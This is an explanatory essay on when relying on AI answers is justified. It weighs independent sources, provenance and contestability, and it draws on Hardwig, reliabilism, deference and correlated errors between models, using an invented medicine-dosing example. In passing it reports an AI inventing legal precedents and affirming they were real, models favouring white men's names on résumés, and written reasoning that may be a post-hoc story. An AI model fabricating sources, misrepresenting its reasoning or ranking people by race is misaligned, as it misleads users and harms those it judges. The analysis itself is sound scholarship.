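# Independent Checking, Provenance and Contestability as Conditions for Relying on AI Answers

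## What is claimed about depending on AI answers?

Relying on an AI answer means believing it, or acting on it, without having established its truth oneself. This is a new form of an old habit, since people have always taken most of their beliefs from what others tell them, such as a date of birth, the distance to the Moon, or a mechanic's account of why the car keeps stalling. Philosophers call this testimony. Because testimony is sometimes wrong, they ask when relying on it is warranted. Reliance is warranted when a person has adequate grounds for it, whether or not the answer is true. A patient who follows a careful doctor's mistaken advice therefore relies on it with warrant. Reliance on a horoscope is unwarranted even when it happens to give the right answer.

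One view is that people are justified in relying on AI answers only while they can consult independent sources, trace where a claim came from, or challenge the answer. Most people would agree, but this can mean several quite different things.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much liquid medicine to give a feverish child who weighs 12 kilograms, and it answers 4 millilitres. (The medicine and its numbers are invented.) At 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the child needs 12 × 10 = 120 milligrams, and a liquid with 30 milligrams in each millilitre delivers that in 120 ÷ 30 = 4 millilitres. But the manufacturer also sells a double-strength version with 60 milligrams in each millilitre, and the right amount of that is 2 millilitres. If the parent has the double-strength bottle, the chatbot's answer is twice the proper dose, and the parent can't tell this from "4 millilitres" alone.

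Very many people now ask questions this way. Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, put ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion a week in November 2026, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家. Google counts users by the month. Its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, have over 2.5 billion, a company figure that appears in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), gave a figure of more than 1 billion for AI Mode, its conversational search. The Gemini chatbot app had also passed 1 billion by late October, as Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). These are the companies' own counts, and they should not be added together because the same people surely appear in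 several of them. Google also shows AI Overviews to people who did not ask for one, so some of the 2.5 billion will have scrolled past.

The form of the answer has changed along with the numbers. A parent using a search engine used to get a list of sources, such as a hospital page, the manufacturer's site and a forum. Choosing from the list involved some checking, because she could see who had written each page and whether two pages agreed. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, point out that AI systems can combine search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in one interface. They worry about what this does to source monitoring, the mental work of remembering and judging where information came from. In July Pichai told investors that Google had joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience, and by November Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings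 Call*, described traditional search as part of the same merger. The links are still there, but they now come after an answer that many people will find sufficient.

### Why nobody can check most of what they know

The parent was never self-sufficient, though, and an account of AI answers that assumes she was starts from a false assumption. The philosopher John Hardwig made the point in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which opens with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat was premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, since "intellect is too small and life too short."

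Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose person A has evidence for some proposition p, and person B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B's belief in p is then rational, Hardwig argues, even if B could not carry out A's inquiry or judge its quality, and perhaps could not follow it. Anyone who denies this has to call a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture irrational, and has to accept that the culture's members become less rational as the culture learns more. B's reasons bear on whether A knows what A is talking about, but they do not strengthen the case for p itself. Philosophers have since argued about whether such reasons count as evidence, a question Almassi (2007) takes up in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, but Hardwig himself noted that most of his argument holds either way.

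On Hardwig's account, the chain of trust has to end with someone who holds the evidence. The parent trusts a pharmacist, the pharmacist trusts a dosing reference, and the reference rests on the work of people who measured what the drug does in children. At each link, B needs reason to think that A has conducted the necessary inquiry. The parent has such reasons with a pharmacist, who has a licence, training and a job to lose. With the chatbot she may have other reasons, such as its good record on medical questions, but she cannot tell from "4 millilitres" whether the system looked up a leaflet for her bottle or generated a plausible number from its training. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, start from Hardwig's argument and add that AI agents will increasingly get their information from other AI agents, which lengthens the part of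 the chain that users see least.

Hardwig also argues that checking does not end a layperson's dependence on experts. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, but then trust in the first doctor rests on trust in the second. This is worth doing, but in Hardwig's words the patient has "only extended and refined this reliance." Raising an objection does not end the dependence either, because only someone with the relevant expertise can tell whether the objection is any good. The exceptions he allows concern the expert's character and position: a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to someone who is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. If Hardwig is right, users cannot stop depending on others, and the claim about AI can sensibly require only that they not depend on the AI system alone.

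### The claim and its three routes

The closest published statement is *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026), which asks when professionals in high-stakes work have adequate grounds for relying on a particular output. It sets three conditions and holds that strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. A system must communicate the limits of its competence, avoid discounting the knowledge of particular users or communities, and give users "epistemic access", the practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output. Access requires a link between claim and evidence that the user can verify, enough information to see why the system chose its sources, and contestability. The account thus covers tracing and challenging an answer. It covers independent sources less directly, by requiring a system to send users to an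 authority when its own answer needs verifying.

Both their version and the simpler one state only a necessary condition, so neither implies that reliance is fine whenever someone can check. A chatbot that gets half its doses wrong is unfit to rely on even when a pharmacist is available to check them. The word "while" in the simpler version also implies that warrant can lapse without any change in the chatbot, because the pharmacy has shut or the leaflet has gone offline. Philosophers who locate warrant in the reliability of the source will find that hard to accept.

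A re-check route here means a way the user can actually test an answer, such as by checking a source, doing a calculation or asking a competent person. A leaflet does not count if the parent cannot read the language it is written in. The three routes in the claim give her different things, which is easiest to see by considering each as if it were the only one she had.

Suppose first that she has only an independent source, meaning one whose errors do not tend to coincide with the AI system's. The chatbot shows no links and cannot accept complaints, but a pharmacist answers the phone, asks her to read out the strength on the label, and works out 2 millilitres, so the child is safe. The parent still does not know where the chatbot's figure of 4 millilitres came from, and the next parent to ask will get it too. Asking the chatbot "are you sure?" would not have replaced this check. In the American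 court case *Mata v. Avianca*, which Karnatak and colleagues discuss, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the precedents it had supplied were real, and it said they were, although it had made them up.

Now suppose she has only provenance, the recorded origin and history of the claim, because it is two in the morning and nobody answers the phone. The chatbot links to the exact passage it used in a clinic's handout, and she catches the error when she sees that the passage concerns the 30-milligram version. But if the clinic had misprinted the dose, the link would have led her to the misprint. Tracing a claim to its source exposes errors introduced between the source and the answer, but not errors in the source itself.

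The third route is contestability, the practical ability to challenge an output, have the challenge judged on its merits, and obtain a correction. For example, a parent with nobody else to ask might use a health service's chatbot that shows no sources but has a button for disputing a dose. A reviewer must rule on each dispute within minutes. She writes that her bottle contains 60 milligrams per millilitre, and the reviewer agrees that this matters and corrects the answer for her and for later users. The reviewer has to work from the same dosing database as the chatbot, so neither would catch a wrong entry in it. The example needs this artificial restriction to isolate contestability, because a reviewer must have something to judge a challenge by, and if that is better than what the chatbot had, the challenge has also brought in an independent source.

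### Where the wording is ambiguous

On the weak reading of the "or" in the claim, warranted reliance requires only one of three routes: an independent source, provenance or contestability. On the strong reading it requires all three. Karnatak and colleagues lean towards the strong reading, since their access condition combines several abilities, but where commercial secrecy prevents full disclosure of provenance, they would accept other audit mechanisms, ways of contesting the output, or summaries of the evidence. The dose example suggests something in between. Each route caught the mix-up over bottle strength, but only an independent source would have caught the misprint in the handout, and only the challenge got the answer corrected for anyone else. The routes a user needs seem to depend on which errors are likely and who else they would hurt.

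It is also unclear whether the user must take the route or only have it available. If she must take it every time, the claim covers almost no cases of reliance, since a parent who has worked out the dose from the label no longer relies on the chatbot for it. Requiring only availability is therefore the more interesting reading, but it needs a defence, because a pharmacist she never calls does nothing for tonight's dose. One defence is that an available route lets her respond if something looks wrong. Another is that other people take it, and their complaints keep the system reliable for her too. Both defences depend on whether people notice when something looks wrong and whether anyone complains. They also depend on how much time, effort, money and expertise a check requires. If checking takes an afternoon in a medical library, the route is not available to the parent in practice.

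Sources differ on who must be able to check. Karnatak and colleagues tie warrant to a particular user in a particular situation. Hardwig instead describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained, and suggests that in such cases the community may be what knows the result, since no single member has all the evidence. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, proposes that weighing the evidence for oneself is a fitting ideal for those who serve as experts but need not be everyone's. On that view, the parent may rely on the chatbot so long as pharmacologists can and do examine what it tells people about doses.

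That would reassure her only if what the experts can check is relevant to the answer she receives, and it may not always be. For the IatroBench benchmark, Karnatak and colleagues gave AI models the same clinical facts, once as a patient's question and once as a physician's consultation. Across 22 scenarios and five models, the models gave more complete guidance when the request was framed as a physician's. In the example that motivated the benchmark, a psychiatrist got detailed instructions for safely reducing a medication dose, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral and so had no reasoning about the dose to inspect. Many of the test scenarios described people for whom referral had already failed or was not available.

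Two options on each of three points make eight different claims, and the weakest and strongest are not very useful. The weakest requires only that someone could take one of the routes, so almost any answer on a public subject passes, including the double dose. The strongest requires every user to take all the routes every time. If it applied to people as well as machines, the parent's trust in her pharmacist would be unwarranted. A version worth testing, between these two, holds that reliance on an AI answer is warranted only while at least one route that could catch the likely errors stays open, without too much burden, either to the user or to someone whose findings would reach the user in time.

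### The same question for a whole society

Much of a route's usefulness depends on other people's work. The parent can phone a pharmacist because a society trains pharmacists, and can compare the leaflet because a manufacturer and a regulator are responsible for it. If the pharmacist starts reading doses off the same chatbot, and the clinic uses it to draft the handout, every route remains available but none of them tests the chatbot's answer. This could happen without any single household acting unreasonably. Marchal and colleagues warn that AI agents could create a false consensus by producing material that looks like the work of many independent sources. Reliance on systems with overlapping training data could also narrow the ways in which people gather and weigh evidence. In the most extreme case, they foresee a "verification crisis", in which it becomes unclear how anyone should settle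 competing claims. Their remedies include public logs of significant model updates, retraction of demonstrably false outputs, and funding for the librarians, journalists and academics who maintain human sources.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought. As AI systems take over that work, people could gradually lose their influence over all three, without any machine suddenly seizing power. To detect this, the paper calls for metrics of human influence in each domain. For culture, it proposes measuring the share of widely consumed content that humans primarily create, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are, and changes in how culture passes from one person to another. It also proposes testing how well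 AI systems can move people emotionally, write persuasively or devise new ideologies. For politics, it suggests measuring the complexity of legislation (a proxy for whether humans can understand it), the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and security services, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still work.

The list does not include checkability. The closest remedy Kulveit and colleagues suggest is requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to humans, but a person can understand an answer without being able to check it, as the parent does with "4 millilitres". Similarly, a society could know what share of its reading matter came from machines without knowing how much of it anyone could check.

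## Must an answer be checkable for reliance on it to be justified?

Suppose a chatbot answers 999 of every 1,000 dosing questions correctly but shows no sources and provides no way to complain. A parent asks it about a dose when she has nobody else to ask. She should not give the dose if relying on an answer is justified only when the answer can be checked, but she may if a reliable source is enough. Philosophers have defended both positions, and some go beyond the second, arguing that she should let a better-placed source replace her own reasoning. One can also value checks highly as protection against error while denying that they are what justifies her reliance.

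### Checkability as part of warrant

Karnatak and colleagues take the strictest view. They call their three conditions "constitutive rather than merely regulative", meaning that meeting them is part of what warranted reliance is. Citations, explanations and confidence scores are only mechanisms that may help. Epistemic access, the condition that concerns checking, can fail at any of its three parts. Claim-evidence linkage fails if the chatbot links to a real handout that does not support "4 millilitres". Inspectable retrieval fails if the parent cannot see why the system retrieved a handout about the 30-milligram version instead of one about hers. Contestability fails if she spots the mistake but has no way to get it corrected.

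The other two conditions cover failures that access would not repair. The first, epistemic humility, is a duty to communicate limits. It still applies when users ask a system to confirm what it said, and an accurate system does not necessarily meet it. On the MetaMedQA benchmark, models that did well on standard medical questions were not always good at recognising when none of the offered answers was right. The second condition is resistance to epistemic injustice. In an audit that Karnatak and colleagues discuss, Wilson and Caliskan changed only the names on identical résumés. In all 27 combinations of model and occupation, the models favoured names associated with white men over names associated with Black men. Recruiters who could inspect and contest the ranking might discover this, but the ranking would still be skewed.

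The access condition goes back to Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990). Craig imagined people in a simple society who need true beliefs and often have to get them from one another. If someone wants to know whether the river is safe to drink from, a person in the camp who has the right answer can help her only if she can tell who that person is. A good informant, in Craig's sense, is both likely to be right and recognisable as such by some sign the inquirer can detect.

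Craig's account supports a weaker conclusion than the one Karnatak and colleagues draw from it. His inquirer must be able to tell good informants from bad ones, which she can do without auditing them. The licence on the pharmacist's wall, for example, is a detectable sign of competence, but it doesn't let the parent see the evidence or raise an objection.

Their argument that no condition can stand in for another also has a gap. They remove one condition at a time and show that a distinct defect remains, such as a system that admits its limits and respects its users but gives them nothing to inspect. This shows that the three defects are different, but not that each one destroys warrant. A car without a spare wheel has a defect but still drives. They also limit the framework's reach by letting the required level of each condition vary with the context and by treating the framework as less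 applicable where an output is only a low-stakes data point.

### Reliability without checkability

In Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), give the example of Peter, who is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers is usually reliable. They apply the same rule to researchers who believe the results of a computer simulation. Durán, in *Beyond transparency* (2025), extends it to algorithms in general, arguing that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. He rejects the idea that somebody must first trace how the algorithm's inner workings led to the output. On this view, called computational reliabilism, a person may rely on a reliable chatbot without knowing how it works.

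This is less permissive than it sounds, because Durán requires more than a high score for reliability. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the original network had picked up a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still considers the original network unreliable, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances that the network had no information about. Durán's "reliability indicators" include technical performance, a sound connection to what experts know about the subject, and scrutiny by communities that test, replicate and argue about the results.

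A system can also be reliable in one setting but not in another. Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local clinicians' judgement. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, imagines a classifier that distinguishes dogs from wolves with a high success rate because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. Someone deciding whether to adopt an animal sees only the high rate and does not know that it holds only for photographs composed in the same way. The parent is in a similar position if the chatbot's record is based on adults' doses.

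Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that generative AI is reliable, meaning that it is very likely to be right, but argues that a trustworthy source must also be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong. A parachute that opens 99 times in 100 but nearly jams every time is reliable but unsafe. The belief that one's lottery ticket has lost, if based only on the odds, is unsafe too, because it would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. Pritchard holds that generative AI could also easily produce a false answer, in ways that users do not expect. Pritchard concludes that users cannot gain knowledge by trusting it alone, but can gain knowledge with its help if they stay alert to errors and check what it tells them.

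The argument works better for knowledge than for reliance. Someone who plans her budget on the assumption that her lottery ticket has lost does not know that it has, but it is sensible for her to rely on the odds. Pritchard also takes chatbots' readiness to withdraw false answers under challenge as a sign that they are indifferent to truth, but they do not always withdraw them. ChatGPT stood by its invented precedents in *Mata v. Avianca*. The argument still raises a real worry about errors that come without warning, because a parent can discount a source that is bad at one recognisable kind of question, but not one whose rare mistakes look exactly like its correct answers.

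### Letting the answer replace one's own reasons

Reliabilists tell the parent when a belief is justified, but not what to do with her own reasons, such as a vague memory that last winter's dose was smaller. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues for preemption, the view that a person who recognises an authority should let its judgement replace her own reasons instead of adding it to them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out the case, based on track records, for extending preemption to AI systems. If a source is right more often than its user, any compromise between their judgements will tend to be less accurate than the source's judgement alone.

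An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument is. Suppose the chatbot answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and the parent 70 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 questions they will disagree on 320, and the chatbot will be right in 285 of those. If she always defers, she is right 950 times. If she follows her own view in a random half of the disagreements, she is right only 825 times. Experiments have found something similar. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI often did better than people alone, but on average no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. In prediction tasks the teams did significantly worse than the stronger partner.

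Lange nonetheless rejects preemption for AI. An authority may not have considered everything the user knows, but the user is tempted to assume that it has if its record is strong. A bad authority can also keep people inside a community with corrupt standards, which is harder for them to notice if the authority never hesitates or contradicts itself as a confused human would. Finally, a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained verdict gives up her reasons without getting new ones.

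Lange instead proposes a "total evidence" view, which treats an AI system's output as one reason to weigh among others. The user still defers by default. She withholds or reconsiders deference if the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, if there are signs of bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the label on the double-strength bottle. Lange and the preemptionists differ most over this last kind of evidence, because some preemptionists, such as Constantin and Grundmann, already allow for reasons to doubt the source itself.

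On the same numbers, she needs a strong reason to overrule the chatbot. It is wrong in only 35 of the 320 disagreements, so a warning sign justifies overruling it only if the sign appears more than eight times as often when the chatbot is wrong as when it is right (285 ÷ 35 ≈ 8.1). A label showing a different strength easily meets that standard. A feeling that 4 millilitres sounds like a lot probably does not, though it may well justify a phone call, because she can call without first deciding who is right. People who cannot check must either defer or overrule, and with a good but imperfect source they will often choose badly.

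Lange thus requires that users be able to see signs of trouble, but not that each answer be checkable. A system needs ongoing checks on its reliability before anyone should treat it as an authority. Lange expected few systems to meet that standard easily, although some medical imaging tools came close because they had passed rigorous clinical validation and doctors could question odd results.

### Checks as a safeguard

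Someone could accept that such checks are needed and still deny that they justify the parent's reliance. A bridge does not become unsafe because its inspector is on leave, but if nobody ever inspects it, it may become unsafe without anyone knowing. On this view, checkability is a safeguard that lets people find errors and notice when a good source has become unreliable.

Ferrario and colleagues come close to this position. They focus mainly on complementarity, where a person and an AI system make fewer errors together than either would alone. They argue that complementarity is "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that it is a sign of a reliable partnership, but a partnership can be reliable without it. They also list monitoring, auditing, openness to challenge, version records and notices of changes among the indicators of reliability. A missing indicator weakens the case for relying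 on a system, but strong indicators of other kinds may make up for it. Karnatak and colleagues deny that other indicators can make up for a lack of epistemic access.

Marchal and colleagues are harder to place because they make falsifiability a requirement but justify it as a safeguard. It is one of their three requirements for a trustworthy AI agent, alongside demonstrable competence and virtues such as honesty, and they include it because engineering cannot remove failure entirely. A falsifiable agent states its claims in a way that would allow someone to prove them wrong. On request, it gives an audit trail that covers the evidence behind a conclusion, the tools it used and how it vetted its sources. People can also ask it how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. Marchal and colleagues compare this to the methods section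 of a scientific paper.

That last demand would have helped the parent a great deal. She could test "4 millilitres, provided the label says 30 milligrams per millilitre" in seconds by looking at the bottle, whereas "4 millilitres" alone gives her nothing to test. The audit trail is harder to get right. Marchal and colleagues warn that the written reasoning of current models can be a plausible story about an answer the model had already reached. Someone who checks such a story learns whether it is plausible, but may learn little about how the system reached the answer.

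### Can an AI system vouch for its answer?

The positions so far mostly treat an answer as evidence, like a thermometer reading. Richard Moran, Edward Hinchman and Benjamin McMyler, who defend the "assurance view" of testimony, think this misses what is special about one person telling another something. Moran describes the speaker as taking responsibility for the truth of what she says, and Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. McMyler emphasises that the hearer can pass challenges back to the speaker. If the parent's sister doubts the dose, the parent may reply that the pharmacist told her so, and the pharmacist is then responsible for defending it. If the assurance view is right, contestability is an ordinary part of testimony, and a user who has nobody to pass a challenge back to has received something less than testimony.

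According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a language model cannot take the speaker's role in testimony because it inherits the products of human testimony through its training text, but not the standing of a speaker who assumes responsibility. Pritchard reaches a similar conclusion from the modest requirement that an informant whom we trust as a person must at least present what she believes to be true. The creationist in Jennifer Lackey's example, who teaches evolution accurately because her job demands it, fails this requirement. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out that she didn't believe them. Pritchard holds that generative AI does not understand what it presents and so cannot believe it, but acknowledges that some researchers disagree.

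*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) takes the other side. People already adjust how much credit they give an AI system according to the subject and its past record, as they do with human informants. The paper argues that anyone who treats AI outputs as testimony must also follow the norms of testimony, even when the system reports on its own inner states. But these norms bind the listener, so a parent can give the chatbot a fair hearing without the chatbot owing her anything in return.

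A chatbot can do part of the speaker's job. If the parent asks why the dose is 4 millilitres, it will give reasons, possibly good ones. However, it has no licence to lose and cannot compensate her if it is wrong. A health service that offers the chatbot under its own name has something to lose, so it makes more sense to pass the challenge to the service. The people who run the service then provide the assurance, and its value depends on their willingness to answer the challenge.

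### A calculator, a false citation and a silent update

A sealed pocket calculator displays 309,524 for 347 × 892. Its owner cannot see inside it, and it cites nothing, yet almost everyone would say that she may rely on it. Reliabilists can easily explain why. Karnatak and colleagues could reply that they did not design their framework for such devices, and that she could do the sum on paper anyway. But she would have no way to check the answer if she had never learned long multiplication and a shipwreck left her alone with the calculator. The calculator would work as well as before, and it would be odd if the shipwreck ended her warrant for relying on it, so the view that reliance is warranted only while someone can check looks wrong here.

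She has grounds to trust her calculator because many people have compared calculators with sums done by hand. If she had instead found on the beach a box of unknown make that happens to multiply perfectly, she would have no such grounds, and it would be rash to believe its first answer. Laurence BonJour raised this problem for reliabilism in 1980 with the example of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against the claim that he has this power. On the simplest form of reliabilism, Norman and the woman with the box are both justified. Durán's indicators of reliability do not obviously solve the problem, because the box's maker may have tested it thoroughly without her knowing. She seems to need some reason to think the device is reliable, but not a check that is still available today.

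The second case is a false answer with good citations, such as one that repeats a misprint in the clinic's handout. The parent can follow the link, see why the system chose that handout and dispute the answer, so she has epistemic access and is still wrong. This is consistent with every position in the debate. Karnatak and colleagues presuppose accuracy as a separate requirement, and for reliabilists, whether her reliance was warranted depends on how often clinics misprint doses. If they almost never do, it was warranted and she was unlucky.

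It is worse if the handout does not support the answer at all and she accepts the answer because a link looks reassuring. Karnatak and colleagues call this "misinformed deference", in which misleading signs of reliability make unwarranted deference look justified. They point out that slowing such users down may not help, because these users are already paying attention to the wrong thing. A checkable answer can therefore be less safe than an uncheckable one if its links persuade people who never open them.

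The silent update is the hardest case. Suppose a chatbot gets 98 per cent of dosing questions right until Saturday night, when its provider replaces the model but keeps the name, and the new model gets 70 per cent right. The parent asks her question on Sunday and can see no change. On Durán's definition, she lost her justification overnight, because a reliable algorithm no longer produces the answers. This assumes that the old and new models count as two processes. If "asking this chatbot" is a single process, its accuracy over the past year is still 97.6 per cent five days after the update. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any belief results from many processes at once, described more or less broadly, and reliabilists have to say which one counts.

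The version of a model now running is surely the one that matters. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, reach a similar result for AI agents using a mathematical account of justified reliance. In their example, an agent checks Oma's draft passport application and records that it is ready, and then Oma edits a required field. The recorded check is still true of the old draft, but the agent is not justified in using it for the new one. In the same way, test results from last month are evidence about the version of the model that was tested then.

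The parent has done nothing wrong. Her evidence on Sunday is the same as it was on Saturday, so if warrant depends only on the evidence a person has, her reliance may even be warranted. She lacks information that others could easily have given her. Someone who tests 20 answers on Sunday morning will find three or more mistakes about 96 times in 100 if the new model is running, and less than once in 100 if the old one is. One tester could protect every user who received the warning. A notice from the provider would at least show that the old results no longer apply, which is why Ferrario and colleagues include the communication of changes among their indicators. The case is good evidence for checks as a safeguard, but someone other than the parent could have done the checking.

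### Who establishes that a source is reliable?

The tester has to know which of the 20 answers are right, and she cannot find out by asking the chatbot. According to the regress argument, people have reason to think a source reliable only if someone has compared its answers with the truth or another source vouches for it. That second source then needs someone to vouch for it too. If the chain leads back to the chatbot, the reasoning is circular, and if it never ends, nobody has a reason to trust any source in it. So, like Hardwig's chain of trust, it must end with someone who has independent access to the truth. Without such checks, nobody could tell good sources from bad ones.

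*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* (Williams, 2026) describes a circularity in AI systems that detect misinformation. Developers cannot know that a flagged claim is misinformation unless they know that their selection process is reliable, and they cannot know that the process is reliable unless they know that the claims it flags are misinformation. Deferring to expert consensus does not easily solve this problem, because someone has to decide which consensus to trust, and experts sometimes agree for practical reasons while still disagreeing about what is true.

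Reliabilists will object that this argument is about knowing which sources are reliable. On their view, a belief that comes from a reliable source is justified even if nobody knows the source is reliable. This view is consistent, but it doesn't help someone choosing between two chatbots. Like the woman who found the box on the beach, she needs to tell which source is reliable, and the regress argument shows that any good reason for her choice must depend on somebody's independent access.

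It is reasonable to require a check that would probably not fail in the same way as the thing it tests, but not one that is completely independent. Requiring complete independence would rule out all knowledge, not only what people learn from AI, because nobody can test eyesight without relying on someone's eyes, or memory without remembering earlier results. Agreement between several unproven sources can therefore be some evidence that they are right, if they do not share their errors. Experience also provides some checks without anyone arranging them, such as whether a bridge stands or a recipe works. But a child's fever often goes down whatever dose the parent gives, so experience would be slow to reveal that a chatbot was slightly wrong about medicine.

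Independent access may become scarcer as AI systems improve. Marchal and colleagues expect that if AI agents come to know more than people do in important areas, evaluators will have to judge outputs less by their accuracy and more by whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. This would be a weaker form of checking, since consistent reasoning can start from a false premise. Independent checking is more likely to remain possible where an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. Few people could work out by hand which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 309,529, if any do, but anyone with a calculator can test a proposed pair.

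The regress argument requires that someone with independent access has tested the source, not that each user be able to check it. Millions of people can therefore rely on the source without testing anything. Sources that change faster need retesting more often, so a chatbot needs it after every update and a calculator only rarely. Williams also doubts that individual citizens should carry the burden of checking, and instead proposes contestation among human "knowledge intermediaries", who pass expert findings on to the public and dispute one another's accounts. Williams prefers this to testing by developers alone, because developers can examine only a very small sample of an algorithm's decisions, and a good result on that sample may not hold elsewhere. The 20 dosing questions have the same limitation, since they would not test the chatbot's tax advice.

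Some errors would escape every tester, however. If all 20 questions concerned the 30-milligram medicine, the chatbot might answer every one correctly, and the parent with the double-strength bottle would still give twice the proper dose by applying those answers to her bottle. No expert can catch that mistake without learning what is on the label, so to catch such errors she needs a check she can do herself, or someone who will ask her to read the label aloud.

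## When does a second source count as independent?

The parent who doubts "4 millilitres" could ask another chatbot, open the page the answer cites, or search the web. If what she finds matches the answer, she will feel surer of it, but this is justified only if a match would have been less likely had the answer been wrong.

Suppose a chatbot and a health website each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions about medicines correctly. If their errors are independent, then in 100 questions both will be right on 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1 (0.1 × 0.1). They agree on 82 questions and are right on 81 of those, so agreement raises a reader's confidence in the answer from 90 to 98.8 per cent. Now suppose the website repeats 60 per cent of the chatbot's errors, perhaps because both relied on the same reference book. Both are then wrong on 6 questions, and each makes 4 errors that the other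 avoids. That leaves 86 questions on which both are right, so agreement raises confidence only to 93.5 per cent (86 ÷ 92). If the website copies every answer from the chatbot, agreement leaves confidence at 90 per cent.

| In 100 questions, the website ... | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Confidence after agreement | Chatbot errors the website exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| errs independently | 81 | 1 | 18 | 98.8% | 9 of 10 |
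| repeats 60% of the chatbot's errors | 86 | 6 | 8 | 93.5% | 4 of 10 |
| copies every answer | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | none |

She learns more from disagreement than from agreement here. Unless the website is a pure copy, the chatbot is wrong in half the cases where the two disagree, so a disagreement lowers her confidence in the chatbot's answer from 90 per cent to 50. Disagreement from a source that shares many of the chatbot's errors is still a serious warning, but it happens less often.

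A second source counts as independent when it is conditionally independent of the first, meaning that, given the true answer, the chance that both are wrong equals the chance that one is wrong multiplied by the chance that the other is. The definition includes "given the true answer" because two good sources will agree most of the time simply by being right. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, shows that a second opinion can add something without being fully independent, but it must be more likely to match the first opinion when that opinion is true than when it is false. Goldman calls someone who fails this test a "non-discriminating reflector". A guru's devoted followers are the obvious example, but a follower who agrees with the guru only 80 per cent of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong.

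In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. It might fail when a follower has chosen the guru carefully, based on a good record, because the choice is then some evidence about the guru. This wouldn't help the parent much unless she knew how the follower had chosen.

Two sources can share errors without having been in contact, so a different publisher or brand does not guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a tempting mistake about voting, which is to assume that a secret ballot makes voters independent. The ballot stops them from influencing one another, but they may all have heard the same misleading witness or learned the same faulty method. Similarly, two medical websites with different owners will both be wrong if they took a figure from the same misprinted table.

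Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective. Ten identical experts who decide alone are in effect checking the same evidence ten times. Wright also argues, against a proof by Dellsén, that less statistical dependence does not by itself make a group more reliable. An expert who checks a colleague's argument for holes and finds none will agree with that colleague more often afterwards, and both may become more reliable. So a pharmacist who reads a chatbot's reasoning before judging a dose can still provide a real check, provided she would have noticed a mistake.

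### Asking another AI model

Two chatbots from different companies may not count as independent sources, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models agree when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. So did pairs of accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions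 that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

This 60 per cent is a different quantity from the 60 per cent in the worked example. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions on which both models were wrong, whereas the example depends on how often one is wrong when the other is. For that one needs the correlation between errors, written ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when two equally accurate sources always err together. If the sources' error rates are p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong on a yes-or-no question is

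p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

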